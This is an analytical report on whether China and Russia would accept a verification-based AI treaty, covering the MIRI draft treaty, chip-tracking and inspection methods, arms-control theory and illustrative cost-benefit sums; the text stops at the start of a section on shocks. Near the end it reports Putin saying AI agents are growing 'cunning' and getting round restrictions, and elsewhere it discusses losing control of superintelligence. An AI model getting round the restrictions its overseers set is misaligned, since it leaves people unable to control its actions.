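# Whether China and Russia Would Join an AI Verification Treaty, and What Could Change Their Position

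## What an AI verification treaty would ask of China and Russia

An AI verification treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits some kinds of AI development or use and lets each party check that the others comply. No such treaty exists, but researchers have proposed several, mainly because they fear that a race between companies and governments will produce a system nobody can control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that cover enforcement in detail. Such a treaty would be of little use without China, whose AI industry is the only one close to America's. Russia's industry is much smaller, but Russia is a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and nobody could easily inspect it against its will.

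People use the phrase "AI agreement" for four different things. A political declaration states what governments intend, and a government that changes its mind breaks no law. An incident channel is an agreed line for warning each other of AI accidents or attacks, like the one Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026. It sets no limits and involves no inspectors. A binding treaty without checks creates legal duties but leaves each party to take the others' word or rely on its own spies. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. A binding treaty with verification adds a way of detecting violations, and this report asks whether China and Russia would join a treaty of this kind. A government can sign a declaration and still refuse verification, because only verification brings in foreign inspectors and exposes secrets.

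### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains an article-by-article draft of a treaty that China and Russia might be asked to sign. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could well kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Their treaty would delay its development for as long as safety research needs, possibly decades. They concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to it. Their draft is more demanding than most treaties that might be proposed. A milder one might only require developers to test new models for help with weapons of mass destruction before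 releasing them widely.

Under the draft treaty, any state could join, but only the United States and China would sit on the first Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. Russia would have no seat at first, and later membership of the council would be negotiated. According to the draft's commentary, the permanent members of the UN Security Council will join only if the treaty suits their security and economic interests.

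The main limits fall on training runs, the long computations that set a model's internal parameters. The draft counts them in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a processor performs:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, parties may not train at all.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, they may not further train a model that existed before the treaty.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report a new run in advance, open all its code and data to supervised review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors standing in the building.
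- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

These numbers are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for R1, so the ban would have covered both, and by mid-2025 roughly 50 to 100 models worldwide had passed 10^24. The threshold was set there deliberately, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. In a few years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a much stronger model than the same run today.

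Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia processors that were the standard chips for AI work in the early 2020s, would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would have to submit a register of the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips in these clusters, and then update it every 90 days. Moving any AI chip would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's consent. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their final site, and any plant where they could not do so would have to stop making AI chips.

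This part offers China an inducement. Sales of AI chips between parties would carry a presumption of approval, which would greatly relax the American export curbs Chinese firms now face. But every transfer of chipmaking machines would need the whole council's agreement, so Washington would keep its hold over China's chip industry and also gain inspectors inside it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would take part without signing, under an arrangement modeled on the one that already lets international inspectors visit its nuclear sites.

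The draft also bans some research, because a cap on computation achieves little if researchers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with less of it. The ban covers better training methods for general-purpose systems, methods that spread a training run over many small sites, and improvements in AI chips or their manufacture. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery stays legal. Each state would need an agency to police its own researchers, and American and Chinese officials could interview those researchers.

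A party with credible information about a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must then give access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only two members are China and the United States, so each could block any inspection of its own sites. As written, the treaty is more demanding for Russia, which would be an ordinary member with no veto and would have to admit inspectors whenever China and the United States agreed.

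States that stayed out would also face penalties. Parties would refuse them AI chips and chipmaking equipment by default, require licences even for ordinary advanced chips, and could cut off their access to rented computing. If parties credibly believed that a state was building superintelligence, they could move from sanctions to sabotage by cyberattack and finally to strikes on data centres. As precedents for military action, Scher and colleagues cite Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, neither of which had a nuclear weapon. For North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, they cite sanctions. The threat of an airstrike therefore seems unlikely to sway Russia, which has nuclear weapons.

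Leaving is also difficult. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but in that time it must give up or disable its covered chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, a condition that appears to have no real precedent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice instead, because an outsider could build a large data centre in about that time and signatories would want to be free to respond. Finke also warns that violations are more likely if a treaty leaves its members too little sovereignty.

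### What inspectors would check, and with what

Verification starts with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and very few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC alone fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could count new chips at those points in the supply chain. Existing chips are harder to trace. National authorities would use sales records and compulsory declarations, and other states would have to judge whether those authorities were being honest. Scher and colleagues guess that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

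Inspectors can confirm that registered chips are where their owner claims by visiting the building, counting the chips and leaving cameras to show that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that this crude method could begin immediately. They also describe a remote method, in which a chip answers signals from servers at known locations and the delay in its reply sets a maximum distance from each server. This method is vulnerable because the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and if the owner extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a study of how to enforce American export rules, gives a similar assessment, listing site visits as established but invasive and the delay method as novel and not invasive.

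Satellites can detect large data centres by their cooling plant, electrical substations and heat signature. A single H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection from space at roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Below that, data centres become harder to distinguish from other buildings. A state could also hide a larger one inside a facility that already uses a lot of power, which is why Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters.

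Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Under the draft, developers could serve an existing model to customers but could not train a large new one, and both happen on the same hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, is the most careful treatment of this problem. It gives verifiers two tasks. They must confirm that the work a developer declares took place as described and obeyed the rules, and that no undeclared work took place at known or hidden sites. The paper then describes six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle be enough for both tasks if states built it fully.

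One layer consists of security features inside the chip that keep a tamper-resistant log of its activity. Two more use devices attached from outside. Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that verifiers can compare it with the declared work. Analog sensors measure power use and similar signals to estimate the total amount of computation. Verifiers then re-run samples of the declared work on a separate machine that both sides trust, and check whether the declared work accounts for that total. The remaining layers depend on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews, and ordinary espionage. Satellite images are only a supplement.

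The layers that depend on people are available now, but most of the technical ones are not. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The 2026 literature has not changed that assessment much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility. It places the ones a treaty would need most at the research stage, including meters on the chip, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and remote off-switches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is a promising research proposal to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster at the one cable joining it to the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

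Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can substitute for verification technology. Inspectors allowed inside a data centre can fit slow cables between groups of chips. This cripples training, which needs the chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but still lets them answer customers' questions. Where nothing else gives enough assurance, the MIRI draft has the chips switched off under guard. But each such substitution gives more foreign inspectors deeper access to the site. This sharpens the transparency–security trade-off, because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other's secrets. The draft offers military and intelligence sites more automated monitoring and less physical access, but the automated tools would face their most capable opponents there.

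Research is the hardest activity to police because much of it needs little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, from stationing auditors in laboratories to scanning a company's code for forbidden work, but warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s, which Scher calls effectively undetectable. Inspectors do have two advantages. Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, so serious researchers eventually need more chips. There are also perhaps only tens of thousands of people able to advance the frontier, few enough for officials to keep track of many of them. The second advantage will fade if AI systems take over the research, because they are easy to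 copy and difficult to interview.

Verification would therefore depend a good deal on staff reporting violations. The MIRI draft forbids parties to punish anyone who reports a violation in good faith and requires them to offer asylum to such people and their families. Scher and colleagues chose not to include cash rewards because some governments might see them as payment for betraying one's country. China and Russia might well see the asylum clause the same way.

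### One illegal training run

Some arithmetic shows what the inspectors would be up against. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision that the treaty uses as its standard. In practice a training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, which is about 29,000 chip-days. With 1,000 chips it would be over in 29 days. (Scher and colleagues give 11.7 days for the same cluster, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, and 50 per cent efficiency.)

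At the price they quote, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million. They would fill 125 standard eight-chip servers and draw around 0.7 megawatts before cooling, far below what satellites can reliably detect. The table shows the same run on clusters of different sizes, with the methods that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful to foreign verifiers. It omits declarations and sales records, which they rate highly at every size shown.

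| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power for the chips alone | Other means rated very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 70 MW | Satellites, power monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7 MW | Satellites, power monitoring, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0.7 MW | Inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
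| 100 | 9½ months | 70 kW | Inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 5 years | 11 kW | Black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

An inspector looking for the 1,000-chip run would thus have to find one unremarkable building within a month, probably through a gap in the sales records or a tip from someone who worked there. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a named company. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China without knowing who owns them, enough for more than a thousand clusters of this size. Most of these chips presumably do ordinary commercial work, but a foreign government would want evidence of that.

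A state that wanted to cheat could also use a declared site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides about three million chip-days a month, and the forbidden run needs 29,000, or one per cent. To rule out such a run from usage records, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chips' use. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, which is easier. Five thousand H100s working for three months would produce about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about sixteen times the MIRI limit. A treaty with a higher threshold would be much easier to verify, but by MIRI's reasoning it might also come too late to prevent anything.

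### Where the three powers stand

The United States leads China in AI, though not by much. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of ability, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Its figures run to about December 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. The German broadcaster DW put it at "just a few months" in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gives a performance gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, with 50 American models to 30 Chinese. Percentages on a test don't convert directly into months, so the two measures differ less than they appear to.

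With a gap of months, neither country could stop alone for long without the other passing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They also list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their proposed treaty, one that China would not face.

Russia is much weaker in AI. *Paranoia lui Putin în raport cu tehnologia riscă să arunce Rusia*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, collects figures on this, drawing on The Times and Radio Free Europe. Stanford ranked Russia 28th of 36 countries in AI capacity, behind Luxembourg and Ireland. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, had bought only 9,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, while Microsoft bought almost 500,000 in 2024 alone. About 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the digital workforce,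 left Russia in 2022. These figures are second-hand, and one bank's purchases are not a national total, but the gap is so wide that better data would probably still show a large one.

Some planners therefore leave Russia out of the founding group. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while states with "much less but non-negligible capability" may not join. Russia fits that description fairly well. Sberbank's 9,000 processors could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over three days if they were all H100s, which the reports do not specify.

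## Why a state accepts or refuses inspection

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Agreed limits covered very little of that, although rivals who cut back together would be no less safe and much richer. Rivals seldom do so, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete, because a government can prove it is keeping a deal by letting the other side inspect. It leaves open why governments so often refuse inspection.

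### Too little inspection and too much

The model has a builder, which could develop a new weapon, and a watcher, which worries that it will. In each round, the watcher either offers to settle their dispute or takes a costly step, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The builder decides whether to admit monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to work on the weapon. An attempt may take several rounds to succeed. The watcher sometimes fails to notice an attempt, though less often with monitors in the country. Under a deal, the builder gets better settlements in return for not working on the weapon, and loses them if the watcher catches it cheating.

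In slightly simplified notation, the builder keeps its word when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race. G is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than after being punished, and c is the cost of an attempt. The discount factor δ, a little below one, makes future rounds count for less. The left side of the formula is what a cheat stands to lose, and the right side is the incentive to cheat.

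In an invented example with no discounting, S is 20, G is 60 and c is 1. If an attempt has a one in ten chance of success each round, the deal holds as long as the watcher would detect at least 17 per cent of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If the chance of success is three in ten, the requirement rises to 79 per cent. So the faster a state can build something, the more closely others have to watch it. An illegal training run that takes 1,000 chips 29 days is fast by the standards of any weapons programme.

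Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to reassure the watcher that the builder is complying. If they aren't, the builder has to admit inspectors. Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how well it is defended, and their government may conclude that it could now win a war or an arms race. The security requirement is that inspection must leave the watcher better off keeping the deal than exploiting what it has learned. A deal is possible only if the least inspection that reassures the watcher also meets this requirement. If inspection gives away secrets faster than it builds confidence, no level of inspection does both. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that when both states can arm, a severe trade-off between reassurance and security for either one is enough to prevent agreement.

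In this model, a builder with no deal refuses inspectors even though everyone already expects it to arm. It refuses because inspections would weaken it in a fight, not to hide the arming. A refusal from China or Russia would therefore be poor evidence that the country meant to cheat.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon, what else is at the site, and the kind of state. Weapons that are small, look like civilian goods, and can be made quickly in many places need more intrusive inspection. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less left to reveal than one where the government controls the news and the army runs the plants. Russia and China are both closer to the second kind, although companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, rather than the army, build China's leading AI models.

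### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing UN inspectors. He lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

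Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use, so France would not accept limits on them without inspection. Britain refused inspection. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and that the French would then see that Britain could not honour its promise to defend them against Germany.

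US-Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count silos. Talks on medium-range missiles failed in the early 1980s, when the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but succeeded in 1987 with much narrower inspections. By then, American officials had realised that they could not accept such sweeping inspections on their own soil. Earlier, according to Coe and Vaynman, the United States had sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

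These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but they involve few negotiations, and Coe and Vaynman chose which ones to study. The medium-range missiles are also a problem for the theory. Soviet missile factories had much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, the change on the Soviet side was that political leaders stopped believing their generals about the danger. If severity is partly a matter of opinion, it is hard to measure in advance, and a government can change its mind without any change in the technology.

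A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. After Iraq, though, any government has grounds to wonder whether the inspectors also work for another government. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided the problem by providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI treaty could likewise allow inspection of commercial data centres and exempt military ones, if the other parties would accept the exemption.

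### Where AI falls

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the theory to technology that has both military and civilian uses, as nearly all technology does. It sorts 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspector will see beyond what the treaty covers.

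| Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Examples | Record of arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Long-range ballistic missiles | Best prospects |
| Yes | Yes | Warships, aircraft | Agreements that rely on national intelligence or restrict inspectors' access |
| No | No | Nuclear technology | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| No | Yes | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems | Almost none |

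Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row the "dead zone", and most AI seems to belong there. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and note that private industry and research organisations do most of the work of developing it. They think states could still ban particular military uses, but not military AI as a whole.

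Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which are visible from space, and no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. That would put superintelligence in the top row. The exception looks weaker in 2026 than it may have in 2024, because the companies that train the most advanced models also sell them, often from the same buildings, and an inspector checking the training would see much of the business. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computation.

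A lot therefore depends on where a treaty sets its limit. If only enormous clusters could break it, AI would be somewhat like battleships, which could be counted from outside. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP covers training runs that would fit in an ordinary building, so it pushes AI back towards the dead zone. The interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that any truck would have been a violation. The MIRI draft partly takes this approach by forbidding commercial as well as military training, and like a ban on trucks, it would cost the economy a great deal.

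The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American think tank, urges Washington to talk to Beijing but not sign anything. It argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and that a compliant research programme is "indistinguishable" from one that breaks the rules. This is close to true for research, since so many useful experiments run on a handful of chips. It is too strong for large training runs, because chips and FLOP are a rough equivalent of tonnage and inspectors can count chips.

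The commentary's naval example doesn't support its point about verification either. Japan left the treaty system openly in 1934, so detecting its withdrawal required no inspection. The trouble was that the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer observed. An AI treaty would carry the same risk, even with perfect inspection, if a party could leave faster than the others could respond. Detection is also of little use without a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), another American sceptic, complains that Washington is reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the process. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the builder complies only because it expects punishment, so monitoring without punishment would not deter it.

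### A rough calculation

A government considering an AI treaty has to weigh something that battleship treaties never involved, the chance that the technology itself causes a catastrophe. The following inequality is the author's own illustration of how the considerations fit together. A state signs if

(r − r′)C > g + s + qk

Here, r and r′ are the chances of catastrophe without and with the treaty, as the state's leaders see them. C is the harm a catastrophe would do, g is the expected gain from racing, and s is what the state loses by admitting inspectors; q is the chance that a rival cheats undetected, and k is the harm if it does.

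If C is 100, r is 5 per cent and r′ is 1 per cent, the treaty is worth 4 to the state. If g is 5, s is 2, q is 0.2 and k is 10, its drawbacks total 9, so the state refuses. These numbers are hypothetical and serve only as a baseline.

Because inspection is mutual, stricter rules lower q and raise s. At the baseline, ending all cheating is worth 2, so a state should reject any rule that does so but raises s by more than 2. Even if an inspection could catch every violation and reveal nothing else, so that s and q both fell to zero, the right side would still be 5 and the state would still refuse.

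Coe and Vaynman reach a more optimistic result for this case. In their model, a deal is always possible when inspection carries no risk, because an arms race only wastes resources and whoever gains from avoiding it can compensate the other side. But AI development may also produce real wealth, which a ban would give up, and the inequality leaves out compensation. For the answer to change, leaders would have to fear catastrophe more (as they might after a shock), expect less from racing, or receive something in return.

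### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman think leaders should expect much less from racing. Advocates of an American race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. If their spies were good enough, they could instead keep up by stealing the technology. A decisive advantage would also require a sudden leap in the system's ability, which is when engineers are most likely to lose control of it. Even if the engineers kept control, whoever ran the system could overpower their own government.

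On this view, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of a trust dilemma, both sides score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a state does better on average by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is holding back too, so even quite poor verification could be good enough.

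The conclusion depends on the score for being left behind. Changing it from 0 to −20 raises the trust required from 11 to 72 per cent. The lower score fits Katzke and Futerman's own assumptions better, since they say that states rank being at an enemy's mercy among the worst outcomes. They are right that a wider gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race makes trust easier, but a decisive weapon also makes misplaced trust more harmful, which makes trust harder.

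Katzke and Futerman's argument can also persuade only governments that already believe in superintelligence. Leaders who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, will see a small r and a fairly large g, and by Katzke and Futerman's own reasoning, general competition in AI is not self-defeating. Beijing's view is disputed. Katzke and Futerman also worry that superintelligence would end liberal democracy in the country that built it. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin might count extra power over their own citizens as a benefit, although they would have to worry about which of their subordinates controlled the system.

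### The sums for China and for Russia

China is close enough behind the United States to hope to win, which raises g, but it is short of chips because the United States controls much of the supply, which lowers g. The largest term may be s. The MIRI draft's register would require Beijing to declare its chips, including any smuggled ones, and inspectors would get some idea of how well the Chinese-made ones work. Like the Admiralty, Beijing would risk revealing how little it has. If the count were low, Washington would learn that its export controls were working and might see less reason to bargain, while a high count would help it find where the controls leaked.

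Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to watch from outside, so Beijing probably needs inspectors in America less than Washington needs them in China. Beijing would therefore have less to gain from mutual inspection than Washington, and more to lose.

A country that is behind can have more reason to sign, because it gives up little by leaving a race it is unlikely to win, and the treaty also stops the leader. If racing is worth only 1 to the laggard instead of 5, the right side of the baseline drops from 9 to 5, which is almost low enough. But a leader that cheats starts from further ahead and does more damage. If k rises from 10 to 30 to reflect this, the right side returns to 9. A laggard should therefore want a treaty that reliably stops the leader and doesn't preserve its lead. The MIRI draft would let each country keep running its existing models, and the best of those are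 American.

Russia's case is different because its signature makes little difference to the risk. If the United States and China both stop, Russia enjoys most of the extra safety whether or not it joins. If one of them cheats, Russia suffers either way, so the qk term drops out. Only the safety that Russia's own membership adds should count in its decision. If that is 0.2 on the baseline scale, g is 1 because Russia has no real chance of winning, and s is still 2, then Russia refuses, because 0.2 is less than the sum of g and s, which is 3.

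Russia may still want the treaty to succeed, because its rank as a great power rests largely on its nuclear weapons, and Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. But this gives Russia a reason to encourage other countries to sign, not a reason to admit inspectors itself.

In principle, then, Russia should need little compensation to consent, since a benefit worth about 3 would cover what it gives up. In practice, it could ask for more because it can veto Security Council sanctions on violators and could host chips and researchers displaced by the treaty. How much it asked for would probably depend on how much trouble it could cause, and relief from Western sanctions is an obvious request.

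### What others could offer or threaten

Access to chips is the most concrete offer to China. In the baseline case it would have to be worth more than 5 to change the decision, and the MIRI draft's presumption in favour of chip sales might be worth that to a country that cannot buy the chips it wants. The American objection is that China would keep the chips if the treaty collapsed, so Washington would have equipped a rival and given up its best leverage. Beijing's worry is that a later US president could cut off supplies again, after Chinese chipmakers had lost customers to Nvidia. Delivering the chips in instalments, each tied to a clean inspection, would reduce the American risk but not the Chinese one.

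The parties could also share the benefits of AI, for instance by giving every member access to the best permitted models or a share of the income from them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar bargain, in which states that forgo nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. The benefits of AI are harder to share. The most valuable systems may be the ones the treaty forbids, and a model that helps chemists find medicines can also help them find poisons, so the leading country would be tempted to share very little. Whoever runs the servers can also cut off other members' access to the models.

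Exclusion can also push a state to join, by making it worse off outside the treaty. A coalition that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could deny outsiders nearly all new advanced chips and the machines to make them. But China already faces much of this and has responded by building its own chip industry. Russia has been under technology sanctions since 2022, so further Western restrictions would have little effect. It would be hurt more if China joined and stopped selling to it, which suggests that the way to put pressure on Russia is through China.

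Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher kind of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the threat is credible, states gain little from racing, so g falls in the inequality and a treaty becomes a less risky way to get the same restraint.

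The threat of sabotage works only if each side can tell when the other is getting close, which inspectors are supposed to make possible. It might also start a war. Katzke and Futerman think a state that was losing the race could persuade itself that a limited attack would stay limited, and they treat this as a reason to avoid the race. The threat also makes inspection riskier to accept, because the MIRI register would list the location of every large cluster in the country, and an enemy planning an attack would want that list. The more seriously Beijing or Moscow takes the threat, the higher s becomes.

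## The argument that only a capability shock would change their position

Offers and threats change a government's calculations slowly, if at all. Some people who want a treaty therefore put their hopes in a capability shock, an event that abruptly changes what a government believes AI can do or fears it will do. They often call a harmful shock a warning shot. They think Beijing and Moscow will refuse inspection until something frightens them, and may then change their minds quickly. Vladimir Putin has said something similar about governments in general.

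### Putin's prediction

At a conference in Moscow on 24 November 2023, Putin said that countries could agree on common rules for AI, as they had on the spread of nuclear weapons. According to *Control of AI can be similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, he said this would be possible "when everybody feels threatened", and that a wish to reach agreements would then appear immediately. He repeated the idea in February 2024 to the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. In the transcript on American Rhetoric, an archive of speeches, he says that nobody can stop AI research, just as nobody could stop the use of gunpowder. But once people realise that uncontrolled development is a threat, he says, "the time will come to reach an international agreement".

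These remarks commit Russia to very little. Putin predicts only a wish to agree, and only after "everybody" feels threatened. BreakingNews.ie's *Tucker Carlson's Putin interview* takes him to mean that Cold War arms control treaties could be a guide. Some of those treaties had inspectors, but Putin did not mention inspectors. He also did not recommend waiting for a disaster. In 2023 he said it would be best if awareness of looming threats were enough to start negotiations. According to TASS's *Putin calls for analysis of all AI-related risks*, he told the same annual conference in 2020 that people should think the risks through beforehand.

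Putin's nuclear comparison also makes Russia's position look stronger than it is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states, including Russia, keep their nuclear weapons, and it requires inspections only of the others. Under an AI treaty with the same structure, Russia would probably be among the inspected states. Putin seems to dislike being in that position. The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival 'Dangerous' Western AI* (2023) reports that on the day he made the comparison, he complained of a Western monopoly over AI and called for Russian technology to rival it.

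Three years later, part of the threat had arrived. On 26 November 2026, Putin told the conference that specialists were calling the previous month "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks using AI. He also said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and were getting round some restrictions, according to TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined*. He proposed national remedies: limits on what agents may do without human approval, more Russian models, and a Russian AI strategy running to 2036. He also warned against "excessive bans". TASS's selection of his key statements, *IN BRIEF*, doesn't mention an international agreement. He may have said more than the agency selected, or he may think that not everybody feels threatened yet. Still, the growing danger seems to have made him want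 stronger Russian AI more than a treaty.

In the same speech, however, Putin said that people used to believe the leader in AI would become "ruler of the world", but that now even the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. He had made that phrase famous himself in 2017. If he means this, he expects less from winning the AI race than he once did. But Russia is far behind in that race, so this is also a convenient thing for him to say.

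### Who else expects a shock to work, and who would not wait

Western researchers usually reason that politicians find an AI catastrophe too abstract to act on until they have seen a small one. At least one American campaigner has openly hoped for such a warning shot. The political scientist John Kingdon argued more generally that a "window" for sudden policy change opens when a problem becomes impossible to ignore, a workable solution is ready, and the politics are favourable. A shock supplies only the first condition. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a small window. Several governments founded AI safety institutes, and a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced a declaration in 2023, but no binding treaty followed.

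In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argue against waiting because they think AI is advancing too fast for the lengthy negotiations of the nuclear age. They want limits before governments build AI into their security systems and before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years. They also doubt that fear leads to restraint, since by their account no great power has ever declined to develop a new technology that it feared a rival would use.

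The nuclear arms control that Putin cites took longer to develop than he suggests. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests, and another nine before the first limits on missiles. The American and Soviet arsenals together eventually held more than 60,000 weapons. In Kissinger and Allison's account, the two governments learned to limit themselves once neither could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Fear alone did not restrain them while either side still hoped to gain an advantage from nuclear weapons.

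### Five shocks and five different answers

Under the inequality introduced earlier, a state signs if (r − r′)C > g + s + qk, meaning the harm the treaty prevents exceeds the combined losses from not racing (g), admitting inspectors (s) and being cheated (qk). At the baseline, the left side is 4 and the right side is 9, so the state refuses. The figures below are also hypothetical, but they show why the kind of shock matters.

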